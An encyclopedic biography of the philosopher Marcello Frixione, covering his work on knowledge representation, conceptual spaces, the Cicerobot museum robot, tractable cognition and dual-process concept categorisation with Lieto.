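# Marcello Frixione: philosopher of mind and cognitive science at Genoa

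## Training at Genoa and early work on representing knowledge, 1986–1994

Marcello Frixione is an Italian philosopher of mind and cognitive science and a full professor at the University of Genoa. Since the late 1980s he has worked on how minds and machines represent knowledge, often with researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics.

Frixione took his philosophy degree at Genoa in 1986 and his doctorate in philosophy of science there in 1993, according to his *Curriculum vitae* (2021). By then he had been publishing in AI for five years. *Marcello Frixione*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists fourteen papers from 1988 to 1993, all co-written, on subjects including proper names, factory systems, music software, machine vision and the logic of belief. Most of them belong to an older kind of AI, in which people wrote down a system's knowledge by hand.

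### What it means to represent knowledge

Knowledge representation is the part of AI that studies how to store what a system knows so that the system can reason with it. A program can store the sentence "whales are mammals" and print it on request, but it cannot infer that whales have lungs unless the sentence has a form that some procedure can combine with other sentences.

Semantic networks, one such form, are graphs whose nodes stand for concepts or individuals and whose links stand for relations such as "is a kind of". In an example from Cardiff University's teaching page *Representation in a Semantic Net*, one link makes person a kind of mammal, another makes a player called Mike Hall an instance of person, and a third gives his team as Cardiff. A program that follows the first two links infers that Mike Hall is a mammal, and can then apply to him whatever the network records about mammals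 in general, so nobody has to enter those facts again for him. The "kind of" link joins two concepts, while the "instance" link joins an individual to a concept, and Frixione's first papers depend on that difference. Lecturers at Middlesex University teach semantic networks as "Good Old Fashioned AI", useful in restricted domains.

A semantic network is a symbolic representation. It stores knowledge in discrete symbols that are open to logical inference, and a reader can identify the node for "person". Subsymbolic representation stores knowledge in numerical values, with no single element standing for a concept. The most common example is the artificial neural network, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes as a simplified model of the brain, made of many units and of weights that measure the strength of the connections between them. Through training, which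 adjusts the weights, a network may learn to recognise faces without being given a symbol for "nose".

A conceptual space, the geometric model of the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, lies between the two. Objects are points in the space, qualities are its dimensions, concepts are regions, and closer points represent more similar objects. Colours, for example, can be placed on three dimensions, each running from 0 to 10: lightness, a scale from green to red, and a scale from blue to yellow. The example below uses invented positions for a typical red, yellow and blue, and places a new colour at (7, 8, 9).

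| Colour | Lightness | Green to red | Blue to yellow | Distance from the new colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 9 | 7 | 3.0 |
| Yellow | 9 | 5 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Blue | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9.4 |

The distance between two colours is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each dimension. Red and yellow are √(4² + 4² + 2²) = 6 apart, red and blue about 7.5, and yellow and blue 10. The new colour is √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3 from red, its nearest neighbour, so it counts as red. Yellow is only slightly farther away, though, and a person would probably call the new colour orange. Once a typical orange is added at (7, 7, 9), the new colour is 1 away from it and counts as orange, without anyone having written a rule for the change.

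The nearest-neighbour rule divides the space into regions, one around each typical colour. Each region is convex, so any shade on a straight line between two reds is also red. Gärdenfors proposed convexity as a mark of natural concepts. A semantic network can record that red, orange and blue are all colours, but somebody has to add separately that orange is closer to red than to blue, whereas in the space this follows from the coordinates. Frixione's first paper with conceptual spaces in its title dates from 1995.

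A cognitive architecture is a general design for a mind-like system that specifies its parts and how they exchange information. If one part uses symbols and another uses a neural network, the designer has to decide how information passes between them. The vision system Frixione later built with Antonio Chella and Salvatore Gaglio is one answer to that problem.

### Does a named individual have a definition?

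Frixione began his work in AI with proper names, a problem philosophers of language already knew well. In 1988, two years after his degree, he, Gaglio and Giuseppe Spinelli published a paper on proper names in semantic networks at ECAI, the European AI conference. A longer journal version followed the next year.

*Are There Individual Concepts?* (1989), by Frixione, Gaglio and Spinelli, starts from two existing systems, KL-ONE and KRYPTON, which used semantic networks called SI-Nets (structured inheritance networks) to hold descriptions. A node in an SI-Net has parts. The concept "parent", for instance, might consist of the more general concept "person" plus the condition of having at least one child. Together these define the concept, so anything that satisfies both is a parent. A system also needs a second store, the assertional knowledge base, for facts about particular things, such as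 the fact that Mike Hall is a person.

Individuals are awkward because they could go in either place. A designer could give Mike Hall his own node among the definitions, an "individual concept" that fits only one thing. He would then inherit properties like everything else, and the system would need just one mechanism. But the designer has to choose what goes into the definition. If it is "person who plays for Cardiff in such a position" and Hall moves to Llanelli, nobody meets the definition any more, and the system no longer represents him. Any other fact about him causes the same problem, since he could have had an entirely different career and still have been Mike Hall.

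Frixione, Gaglio and Spinelli treated definite descriptions and proper names differently. Definite descriptions, such as "the oldest living person", can have definitions. The definition stays the same when the person who meets it changes, as it does in ordinary speech. Proper names in the strict sense have no definition, so they appear only in the assertional knowledge base. Hall's transfer then requires correcting one fact in the system. The three used this approach in PROCNE, a knowledge representation tool that combined logic with SI-Nets.

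The treatment of names is close to the one that the American philosopher Saul Kripke defended in lectures in 1970, in which a name refers to its bearer without relying on a description. It also shares the standard difficulty with that view. "The morning star" and "the evening star", used as names, both refer to Venus, but astronomers had to discover this. If the names carry no descriptive content, it is hard to see what someone has failed to understand when they accept a claim made with one name and doubt the same claim made with the other. A program can record the identity in its assertional store as another discovered fact, but this does not solve the philosophical puzzle.

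Frixione returned to the question in later work. He, Gaglio and Spinelli later wrote a book, *Representing Concepts in Semantic Nets* (1992), and Frixione and Lieto cited the 1989 article in *The Computational Representation of Concepts in Formal Ontologies* (2010), a paper about a newer generation of systems.

### Symbols against subsymbols

Definitions, nodes and assertions are all symbols, and in the late 1980s it was no longer obvious that a theory of mind should be built from symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the symbolic approach in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They pointed out that classicists and connectionists both accept that the mind contains representations, but only classicists hold that these have a syntax, so that complex thoughts consist of simpler ones in a definite arrangement, as sentences consist of words. Their best-known argument is that people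 who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A system that assembles thoughts from parts has this ability automatically, while a neural network might learn one thought without the other. They allowed that a symbolic mind could still run on neural networks.

Connectionists replied that the real laws of thought hold at a subsymbolic level, below concepts and above nerve cells. On this view, rules and logical inference describe a network's behaviour only roughly.

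In 1989, three years after his degree, Frixione surveyed the field with Spinelli and Gaglio in a five-page paper, "Symbols and Subsymbols for Representing Knowledge: A Catalogue Raisonné". The subtitle is the art historian's term for an annotated list of an artist's works. The paper appears first in the *Proceedings of the Eleventh International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, under the heading "Foundations".

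Three years later Frixione and Spinelli returned to the subject from the perspective of philosophy of mind, in "Connectionism and Functionalism: The Importance of Being a Subsymbolist". Functionalism defines a mental state by its role, which consists of its causes, its effects, and its interactions with other states. On this view, fear of a dog is the state that a growl causes and that makes a person back away, whatever it is made of. Functionalism suits symbolic AI very well, because a programmer can set up one data structure per belief and give each the right causes and effects.

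Neural networks fit less comfortably, because the same weights take part in nearly everything that a network has learned, so there may be no separate item that plays the role of the belief that the dog is dangerous. One could conclude that beliefs, as people ordinarily speak of them, do not exist, or one could keep functionalism and look for the roles at a finer level. *Microfunctionalism*, an essay from the same debate, recommends the second course. It holds that the mind is still a matter of inner roles, but that these do not correspond neatly to everyday terms such as "believes" and "wants". If the finer roles are the ones that make a mind, a symbolic program could reproduce everything a person claims to believe and still lack the internal organisation that a mind needs.

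### Hybrid systems: factories, music and vision

In practice Frixione worked with both kinds of representation. Antonio Camurri co-authored half of his fourteen dblp entries for these years, and Renato Zaccaria co-authored most of those. The first, from 1990, combines the SI-Nets of the papers on names with Petri nets to represent flexible manufacturing systems. Petri nets are diagrams in which tokens move from place to place to show how a process is progressing. Another paper from that year is about planning in assembly tasks.

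HARP, the best known of these projects by title, was a program to assist composers. Camurri, Corrado Canepa, Frixione and Zaccaria presented it in the magazine *Computer* in 1991. Two years later, Camurri, Frixione and Zaccaria described a system for musical knowledge that combined symbolic and "analogic" representations. An analogic representation shares the structure of the thing it represents, as a map does with a landscape. A system for music needs both kinds because a composer cares about both the word "crescendo" in a score, which is a symbol that a program can reason about, and the swelling of the sound, which is a curve over time.

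Vision raised the same issue in a harder form, because a camera's numbers must be turned into facts before a program can reason with them. Frixione first published on vision in 1991, with co-authors including Chella. In 1992 he, Chella and Gaglio published *Integrating Subsymbolic and Symbolic Processing in Artificial Vision* with Ardizzone.

### Belief without omniscience

Frixione also published a paper in pure logic in the year of his doctorate. In the standard logic of belief, which goes back to the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), an agent believes a sentence if it is true in every possible world that the agent's beliefs leave open. If the agent believes *p* and also believes that if *p* then *q*, both are true in each of those worlds, so *q* is true in each of them and the agent believes *q* as well. The same reasoning applies to anything that follows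 from *q*, however long the chain. Anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic therefore believes every theorem that follows from them, including those that no mathematician has proved. Logicians call this logical omniscience, and it is plainly false of people.

Frixione was the fourth author of *Non-Omniscient Belief as Context-Based Reasoning* (Giunchiglia, Serafini and colleagues, 1993), which avoids the result by placing the reasoning within contexts. A context is a small logical theory with its own language, starting facts and rules of inference. The agent has one context, and an observer who reasons about the agent has another. A further rule lets the observer conclude that the agent believes a sentence when that sentence can be derived in the agent's context.

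Suppose a commuter knows that today is a public holiday, that holidays have the Sunday timetable, and that the Sunday timetable has no 8:05 train. Her context has a rule that permits only one step of inference. She concludes that the Sunday timetable applies, but not that the 8:05 won't run, so she walks to the station to catch it. The observer's context has no such limit. The observer derives from the same facts that the train will not run, but has no ground for concluding that she believes so. Possible worlds cannot describe her beliefs, because the train does not run in any world that fits all three of them.

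Giunchiglia's *Agents as Reasoners, Observers or Believers* (1995) extends the approach to what agents believe about each other's beliefs, again with a logical theory for each point of view. Giunchiglia and Giunchiglia (1996) first specify ideal believers, who draw every conclusion, and then change the specification to obtain real ones. Part of the approach's attraction was practical. In *Modelling (Un)Bounded Beliefs* (1999), which cites the 1993 paper, Ghidini complains that logics with a single theory lack modularity and look little like the programs meant to implement them.

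Ghidini calls the division into separate modules a partial solution, which seems fair. Contexts let a logician state a limit on reasoning exactly, but somebody still has to choose the limit. The commuter could equally have managed two steps of reasoning, or two on some days, and only psychology can settle which limits people really have.

In 1994, the year after his doctorate, Frixione published his next book, *Logica, significato e intelligenza artificiale* ("Logic, Meaning and Artificial Intelligence"). He wrote it alone and in Italian, after six years of joint papers. Philosophie.ch's *Marcello Frixione* lists the publisher as Franco Angeli of Milan.

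## Salerno and the robot research with Chella and Gaglio, 1995–2008

In 1997 Frixione became a researcher in computer science in the Department of Communication Sciences at the University of Salerno. He became associate professor of philosophy and theory of languages there in 2002 and full professor in 2007, according to his curriculum vitae. His teaching crossed both fields. He was already teaching the logic course in 2001, while his post was in computer science, and from 2004 to 2008 he taught artificial intelligence in the philosophy faculty of Vita-Salute San Raffaele University in Milan, where he then taught formal logic until 2011.

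Much of his research in these years was on robots. dblp lists eleven papers from 1995 to 2008 that he wrote with Antonio Chella and Salvatore Gaglio, both of the University of Palermo. Gaglio had worked with him on proper names and Chella on machine vision. The three developed their designs at Palermo's RoboticsLab.

### From a camera image to a sentence

In *A cognitive architecture for artificial vision* (1997), Chella, Frixione and Gaglio used an intermediate level of representation to get from a camera's numbers to statements such as "there is a hammer on the table". Their architecture has three parts, which they later called areas. The subconceptual area processes the sensor data. The conceptual area places what the camera has picked up in a conceptual space, Gärdenfors's geometric model. The linguistic area describes the result in logic, using a semantic network.

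The middle area gives the symbols something to refer to. In a semantic network alone, "hammer" connects only to other symbols, such as "tool" and "handle". Here it also corresponds to a set of points in the space, and those points come from measurements.

Each point in this space represents a simple solid called a superquadric. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio called such a point a "knoxel", by analogy with "pixel", and explained it fully in *Conceptual Spaces for Computer Vision Representations* (2001). A knoxel consists of eleven numbers: three for the solid's size along its axes, two "form factors" for how rounded it is, and six for its position and orientation. Form factors well below 1 produce square edges and values near 1 produce round ones, so a single formula covers boxes, cylinders and spheres.

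One of their examples is a scene with a hammer and a box. Suppose that someone holds the hammer upright in front of the camera. Programs in the subconceptual area find edges and contours in the image and fit solids to them, which yields a long thin cylinder and a small block, besides the box. In the conceptual area the hammer then becomes two points, with values such as these invented ones:

| | Handle | Head |
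|---|---|---|
| Half-length on each axis (cm) | 1.5, 1.5, 15 | 5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Form factors | 0.1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Centre (cm) | 0, 0, 15 | 0, 0, 31.5 |
| Angles (degrees) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The linguistic area contains the general knowledge that a hammer has a handle and a head. Once the system has matched both points, it adds the statement that a hammer is present and records which solid is the handle and which is the head.

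A real scene contains many solids, and testing every combination of them against every known object would take too long. The system therefore has a focus of attention, which Chella and colleagues compare to a spot of light that scans the scene. Two kinds of expectation guide it. Linguistic expectations come from stored knowledge. For example, a cylinder that could be a handle suggests a hammer, so the focus moves to where the head should be. Associative expectations come from experience. If the system has often met hammers together with boxes, it looks for a box nearby when it finds a hammer. A neural network with delayed connections moves the focus by settling on one stored pattern and, after a delay, moving to the next, as from the handle to the head.

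The design both breaks objects into parts and measures how similar they are, which other vision methods of the time did separately. Standard classifiers measured similarity but usually treated each object as a whole, while methods that broke objects into parts had no ready measure of similarity. In the conceptual space, a hammer has parts, and each part lies at some distance from every other solid. The designer can also weight shape and position separately, so two identical boxes 200 cm apart are at distance 0 if only shape counts and at distance 200 if only position counts.

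However, the measure can give a difference in shape where there is none. A box with half-lengths 4, 2 and 1 is the same object as a box with half-lengths 2, 4 and 1 turned through 90 degrees, but the two descriptions differ in shape by √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. Chella and colleagues listed the choice of dimensions and distance measures as open problems.

They also reported that a single-layer perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, could tell boxes, cylinders and spheres apart. They took this as evidence that each concept is a convex region, as Gärdenfors requires of natural concepts. It is weaker evidence than they suggested, because a single-layer perceptron can draw only flat boundaries, so the regions it assigns to the three shapes are convex whatever the concepts are like. The result does show that convex regions are enough to sort these shapes. Shape is only part of what people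 know about hammers, and a hammer-shaped paperweight would pass the test. Some concepts, such as "owner", have no shape.

### Motion and action

*Understanding dynamic scenes* (Chella, Frixione and Gaglio, 2000) extended the framework from static scenes, such as the hammer scene, to processes and actions. It represented a simple movement as a single point rather than a series of still frames, on the hypothesis that people also categorise simple movements as wholes.

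The method uses Fourier analysis, which breaks any changing quantity into a sum of regular waves. If a hand waves from side to side, its horizontal position over time is roughly an average value plus one slow wave, with small contributions from faster ones. Each original dimension therefore splits into several, one for the strength of each wave. For an object at rest, all the waves have strength zero, so the old space is a special case of the new one.

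A situation, such as a robot moving towards a table, consists of several such points at once. An action is a jump from one situation to another, in which some of the points suddenly change place. The linguistic area describes an action by its precondition and its effect. For "avoid", the precondition is a blocked path and the effect is a free path.

In 2000 Frixione, Chella and Gaglio illustrated the framework with a vision system that watched people moving and interacting. The illustration showed that the parts could work together, but it is weaker evidence than a measured success rate. Their next papers moved towards robots that act. A 2001 paper used the space to interpret the situation calculus, a standard logical language for actions, and a 2002 paper linked descriptions of actions to perception in a mobile robot. Two 2003 papers were about "anchoring", the problem of keeping a symbol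 attached to the object that a robot's sensors are tracking.

### A museum guide that rehearses its route

The fullest test was Cicerobot, a tour-guide robot. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio described it at a symposium on machine consciousness in *Planning by imagination in Cicerobot, a robot for museum tours* (2005). It was a commercial wheeled robot with a pair of cameras, a laser rangefinder and sonars, and it ran in the computer engineering department at Palermo and in the Archaeological Museum of Agrigento.

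In one experiment, a user asked the robot through a hand-held computer to find a photograph of a particular object and then come to the user. The robot first made a rough symbolic plan for getting from one room to another. It then simulated the plan in its conceptual space, which held a three-dimensional map of the building. Chella and colleagues called this step imagination. Each point in the space had a marker showing whether the robot had perceived or only imagined what the point represented. In the simulation, the edge of a table blocked the way to a door. The system classified this as a blocked path, looked up the action that leads to a free path, and revised the route before the robot moved.

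When several actions were possible, the robot could choose the one whose expected result lay closest to the goal in the space. Earlier planning programs such as STRIPS used logical inference to check whether an action was possible, so someone had to write down every relevant fact as a sentence. Cicerobot did much of this checking with geometry. For example, it could tell whether it would fit between a table and a wall by comparing its own width with the width of the gap, both of which it could read off the map.

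During the actual run, the robot steered around a person who crossed its path. When people were standing at its destination, it made a new plan to reach another copy of the object. Chella and colleagues reported the same behaviour in the museum, but they did not compare the robot with one that planned only in symbols, so they did not measure how much the simulation helped. The linguistic output is easier to judge. In Chella and Gaglio's *In Search of Computational Correlates of Artificial Qualia* (2009), which Frixione did not co-write, the robot describes one view of the museum by stating that its path is free and that there is an armchair in front, another on the right and a column on the left.

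### Self-consciousness as higher-order perception

In the 2005 paper, the three claimed that their architecture "has all the means for artificial consciousness". They relied on the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who had argued that consciousness arises at an intermediate level of the mind, where the results of unconscious processing appear. They identified that level with the robot's conceptual area. They also compared the area to a global workspace, a shared store through which separate processes exchange information. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious by entering the workspace.

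In *A cognitive architecture for robot self-consciousness*, Chella, Frixione and Gaglio (2008) distinguished first-order perception, which is the robot's immediate perception of the outer world, from higher-order perception, which is its perception of its own inner world. A guide robot that perceives a column has a first-order perception. It would have a higher-order one if it also registered that it had detected the column, planned to pass on the left and then changed its plan.

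To represent this, they introduced second-order points. An ordinary point stands for a solid and its motion, so a museum visitor is represented only as a few moving shapes. A second-order point stands for a self-reflective agent, which may be the robot itself, a person, or another robot. The robot would thus represent both itself and its visitors as having perceptions of their own.

A working robot used the three-area architecture and planning by simulation. The second-order points were a proposal for modelling self-reflection, and in 2008 Chella and colleagues reported no result for them beyond the notion itself. Chella and Gaglio had presented the approach at a symposium in Virginia the year before, in a paper they wrote alone, *A Cognitive Approach to Robot Self-Consciousness* (2007).

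The three acknowledged that they lacked the computing power they needed. The robot had to reconstruct a moving scene in three dimensions in real time, and in 2005 the available methods could do this only for simple scenes with a few slow objects. Memory was also an obstacle, because the robot would have to keep everything its conceptual space had contained since it started running. If every new record contained full copies of all the earlier ones, the records would double in size at each step, and after thirty steps a record would be about a billion times as large as the first. A single shared log avoids the doubling, but it still grows for as long as the robot runs. In 2008 they left the problem of how the robot could summarise its own past for future work.

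Ten years later, Chella helped to make an objection that a faster computer would not answer. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy*, Manzotti and Chella (2018) argued that research on conscious machines keeps repeating the same two-step mistake. Researchers first pick something more manageable than experience, such as a global workspace, integrated information or the interaction of a body with its surroundings. They then redefine consciousness until it amounts to little more than what they picked, without ever explaining why that should give rise to consciousness.

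Manzotti and Chella name neither Frixione nor the 2008 paper, but their argument applies to some of the work with him. The conceptual area is intermediate in the sense that it lies between sensor data and language, and there is nothing fallacious about that. The mistake would be to conclude that the robot is conscious because information reaches this area. Frixione, Chella and Gaglio said in 2005 that consciousness arises there, and they appealed to global workspace theory, one of Manzotti and Chella's main examples. The 2008 proposal is safer if "self-consciousness" means only that a system keeps track of its own states, which a robot can do whether or not it feels anything. Chella and Gaglio took this cautious line in 2009, when they wrote of "artificial qualia" without assuming that the robot had experiences.

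Manzotti and Chella's alternative has trouble passing their own test. They suggest that the experience of a yellow banana is the banana itself, insofar as it affects the perceiver's body. But a banana also affects a camera, and it is no clearer why causing what a body does should amount to experience than why being in a workspace should. They answer a different worry, about dreams and hallucinations, by saying that objects met in the past can still have effects, and they concede that the matter needs much more discussion.

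Chella has since worked on robots that talk to themselves. In *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (2020), Chella, Pipitone and colleagues outlined a design in which a robot can do this aloud, so that the people working with it can follow what it is doing.

### Computations that no brain could finish

In 2001, while working on robots with limited computing power, Frixione published "Tractable Competence", a single-author paper on the limits of human minds, in *Minds and Machines*. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a person can do in principle, from performance, what the person manages with limited time and memory. Someone who knows how to multiply has the competence to multiply twenty-digit numbers, even if they would lose their place halfway through. Theories of competence therefore usually leave out limits of time and memory.

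Frixione argued that some of these limits belong in the theory of competence. Losing one's place in a long multiplication is a lapse that can be avoided by writing the steps down. But other tasks need an amount of computation that grows so fast that no finite brain could complete them, even for everyday cases. A theory on which the mind solves such a task is wrong about what the mind computes.

According to one theory, people keep their beliefs consistent by checking them all against each other. For beliefs about *n* separate claims, each either true or false, there are 2ⁿ combinations to consider. The last column of the table is based on an assumed rate of a trillion checks per second.

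| Claims (*n*) | *n*³ | 2ⁿ | Time to check all 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | a billionth of a second |
| 20 | 8,000 | about 1 million | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 19 minutes |
| 100 | 1 million | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 billion years |

A hundred claims is a modest number for a person, but the check would take almost three times the age of the universe. A brain a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more claims.

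Clever methods avoid most of the search in many cases, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares problems of this type to a jigsaw whose picture is missing or misleading. Solving it may take a painstaking search, but anyone can see at once whether a finished puzzle is right.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*³. Later writers cite Frixione's paper as a source for applying this standard to the mind, and call the resulting view the P-Cognition thesis, after P, the class of problems that meet the standard. The standard is rough, because a method that needs *n*²⁰ steps meets it but takes 10⁴⁰ steps for a hundred claims, far more than the exponential search.

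The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij made the main refinement in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008). She agreed that limited resources constrain what minds can compute, but thought that the usual standard of tractability could rule out true theories. The time a task takes may grow exponentially with only one feature of the input, and people can cope with the task if that feature stays small. For example, if a person has a hundred beliefs and only five are in doubt, there are 2⁵, or 32, combinations to check, however many other beliefs are settled. Van Rooij proposed counting such tasks, called fixed-parameter tractable, as tractable.

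The refinement keeps Frixione's demand but makes it harder to apply. A psychologist can no longer reject a theory just because its task is exponential in general, and a defender of the theory has to name the feature that stays small and show that it stays small in the situations people face. If the brain only approximates the hard task by shortcuts, then those shortcuts compute some easier function, and a theory of competence ought to describe that function. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) recommends the fixed-parameter standard for artificial intelligence too, since computers are also finite.

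## Concepts, typical cases and the work with Lieto, 2007–2020

In 2007 Frixione turned from the question of what minds can compute to the study of concepts, with a chapter called "Do Concepts Exist?" Frixione and Lieto later cited it in *Representing Concepts in Formal Ontologies* (2012) as a source for the doubt that concepts form a single kind of phenomenon.

Part of the trouble is that philosophers and psychologists use the word "concept" differently. Psychologists usually mean a mental representation of a category, which people use to sort things and learn about them. Philosophers usually mean a component of thought, and many of them hold that having a concept involves drawing inferences with it and sometimes justifying them. The two groups can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke took her studies of infants to show that newborns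 already have the concept of a physical object, while some philosophers think they show that babies represent objects before they have any concepts.

Psychologists also disagree among themselves. Some think people store a prototype of a category, a summary of its members' typical features. Others think people store exemplars, remembered individual members such as particular cats. On a third view, a concept is part of a small theory, as "cat" is part of a theory of animals. Each view explains some of the experimental results.

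The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in *Concepts Are Not a Natural Kind* (2005) that no single theory will explain all concepts. A natural kind is a class whose members share many scientifically important properties, as samples of gold do, and Machery thought that the things psychologists call concepts have too little in common. In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), he recommended that psychologists drop the notion. Khalidi, in *Concepts* (2023), defends concepts as a real kind and points out that research on them uses different levels of explanation. If so, finding two brain systems need not mean that there are two kinds of concept.

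Frixione and Lieto came close to Machery's view when they called the notion of concept "spurious from a cognitive point of view". They did not have to decide whether he was right, because they wanted to build systems with the abilities that people usually explain by concepts, regardless of which part of the system should be called a concept.

### What a definition leaves out

Frixione supervised Antonio Lieto's doctoral thesis at Salerno, *Non Classical Concept Representation and Reasoning in Formal Ontologies*, from the 2008–2011 doctoral cycle. Lieto calls him "a real guide" in the acknowledgements. Their first joint paper came out in 2010, and dblp lists a dozen by 2017, some with other co-authors.

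Most of these papers are about formal ontologies, which in computing are logical descriptions of the kinds of things in a domain and their relations. Web developers write ontologies in languages such as OWL so that programs can combine information from different sites. OWL uses a description logic, which defines concepts by strict conditions, as the SI-Nets in Frixione's early papers did.

Few everyday concepts have such a definition. In Frixione and Lieto's example, an ontology can include the rule that every dog is a mammal, but not the rule that every dog has four legs or a tail, because some dogs have lost them. A correct entry for "dog" therefore allows any number of limbs and either one tail or none. It omits most of what people know about dogs, including that they usually bark.

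In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed how much people rely on such knowledge. Her experiments revealed typicality effects, in which people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance. Typical features matter even where a definition exists. People know that a grandmother is the mother of a parent, but they often recognise one by her age and her manner with children. Frixione and Lieto did not regard this as a fault in human thinking, because any person or machine with limited information has to work this way. Neither can do a chemical analysis each time it needs to identify water.

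Early semantic networks allowed typical features with exceptions, but their designers left the meaning of the links imprecise. Another line of research gave up exceptions in return for a clear logic. It includes KL-ONE, the system from which Frixione had started in his work on proper names, and its descendant OWL. The reason for giving up exceptions was that if they could cancel any condition, a program could no longer infer from the definition of "parent" that every parent is a person. Logicians have since developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Frixione and Lieto found that these still had theoretical and practical problems, and that most developers of ontologies preferred to do without them.

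### Pet fish and polka-dot zebras

Adding typical features to the definitions would not be enough, because prototypes do not combine as definitions do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this with pet fish. Anything that meets the definitions of both "pet" and "fish" is a pet fish. But a typical pet is furry and warm, a typical fish is greyish, and a typical pet fish is none of these. Since Fodor held that people form thoughts by combining concepts, he concluded that concepts cannot be prototypes.

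Lieto, Chella and Frixione (2017), in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*, used a similar example to argue against fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. Suppose this degree measures typicality, and Pina is a zebra with polka dots. She is a poor example of a zebra, so "Pina is a zebra" might score 0.2, but she is an excellent example of a polka-dot zebra, so "Pina is a polka-dot zebra" should score 0.97. However, the usual rule gives a conjunction the lower of its two parts' scores, so "Pina is a zebra and a polka-dot thing" scores at most 0.2. Changing the rule does not help, because in logics of this sort a conjunction never scores higher than either of its parts.

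In a conceptual space, the combination of two concepts is the overlap of their regions, and the overlap has its own centre. On a single scale, for example, zebras might occupy the stretch from 0 to 6, with its centre at 3, and polka-dot things the stretch from 5 to 11, with its centre at 8. Polka-dot zebras then occupy the overlap from 5 to 6, with its centre at 5.5. If Pina is at 5.5, she is a perfect polka-dot zebra, although she is 2.5 away from both the zebra centre and the polka-dot centre.

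This shows how a good example of a combination can be a poor example of both its parts, but it does not always predict what that good example will be like. A typical pet fish lives in a tank, which typical pets and typical fish do not. People know this from seeing how others keep fish, and the centre of the overlap between the two concepts need not reflect it. The argument against logic also applies only to logics that use degrees of truth to measure typicality. A logic can instead contain separate statements about what typical members are like. Lieto's publication list for 2019 includes a paper with Gian Luca Pozzato that uses a description logic of typicality to combine concepts.

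### Two components for one concept

Frixione and Lieto proposed giving the two jobs to different components. Fodor had already separated the two, holding that most concepts are symbols with no internal structure and that prototypes only help people recognise what the symbols refer to. Frixione and Lieto kept the separation but thought that many concepts do have structure, which an ontology can describe.

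In their design, a classical component holds strict conditions in a description logic, and a typicality component holds prototypes and exemplars. The typicality component can add to what the logic implies, for example that a dog probably has four legs, but it cannot overrule the logic. It needs both prototypes and exemplars because they are useful in different cases. A penguin is far from the prototype of a bird, but someone who remembers that one penguin was a bird can easily classify the next.

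They connected this division with dual process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow thinking that follows explicit rules. Recognising Fido as a dog by his bark and wagging tail is fast, while working out where "dog" belongs in a taxonomy is slow and takes training. They presented the connection as plausible at first sight and did not run an experiment of their own to test it.

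In 2012 Frixione and Lieto proposed classifying a new item by logic first and treating any conclusion it reached as final. If the logic gave no answer, the item would be compared with prototypes and then with exemplars. They expected to need these comparisons often, because few everyday concepts have usable definitions. The system that followed reversed the order, making a fast guess first and then checking it with logic.

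### From a big fish to a whale shark

Lieto, Frixione, Daniele Radicioni of the University of Turin and two others built the system. Lieto, Minieri and colleagues described it in *A Dual Process Architecture for Ontology-based Systems* (2014). It reads a short description, such as "The big fish eating plankton", and names the thing described.

The system first converts the description into values in a conceptual space with nine domains, including size, colour, location, feeding and locomotion. It then measures the distance to each stored prototype. The lion's prototype, for instance, includes a beige colour, a home in the savanna and a running speed of 40 km/h. A description seldom mentions every domain, so the system uses a default distance for the missing ones. The best match for the plankton eater was a whale.

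Next the ontology checks the guess. Whales are mammals and no mammal is a fish, so the system rejects "whale" and tries the next candidate. If none passes, the system categorises the description using the ontology alone. With an ontology from the BBC's wildlife site, the checked answer was "whale shark", a very large fish that eats plankton. The system returns both the first guess and the checked answer, and can briefly state the reason for rejecting a guess.

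Some of the distances are hard to defend. For the locomotion domain, the designers numbered the ways of moving from 1 to 8, in the order swim, dig, crawl, walk, run, roll, jump and fly. A swimming animal therefore counts as more similar to a digging one than to a walking one, only because digging is closer to swimming in the list.

### How well it worked

Thirty people had supplied the expected answer for each description. The table combines the 2014 tests with a later one from *Extending Ontological Categorization Through a Dual Process Conceptual Architecture* (Lieto, Radicioni and colleagues, 2016).

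| Descriptions | Ontology | Conversion into values | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39, animals | Animal in Context | Supervised by people | 37 (95%) |
| 39, animals | BBC Wildlife | Supervised by people | 36 (92%) |
| 40, mixed | OpenCyc | Supervised by people | 31 (77.5%) |
| 87, mixed | OpenCyc | Automatic | 59 (68%) |

For the 40 mixed descriptions, Google found the expected answer 26 times and Bing 23 times. The system had an advantage in this comparison, because people had supervised the conversion of its input, while the search engines of 2014 had to interpret the wording without help.

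The system did best with descriptions of shape, colour and size. It failed to find "castle" from "the place where kings, princes and princesses live in fairy tales" because nothing in the space corresponded to fairy tales. In the automatic test, most of the errors came from the language processing, which handled 54 of the 87 descriptions correctly. The system categorised 50 of those 54 as expected, and got 9 of the other 33 right from partial or faulty information.

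These results support the conceptual space more than the logical check. In the animal tests, the conceptual space alone gave the expected answer 37 times out of 39, and neither ontology improved the score. The BBC ontology lowered it by one, possibly because people too had answered "whale". Because the logical check is meant to correct common mistakes, agreement with people is a poor test of it, though a fair test of fast guessing.

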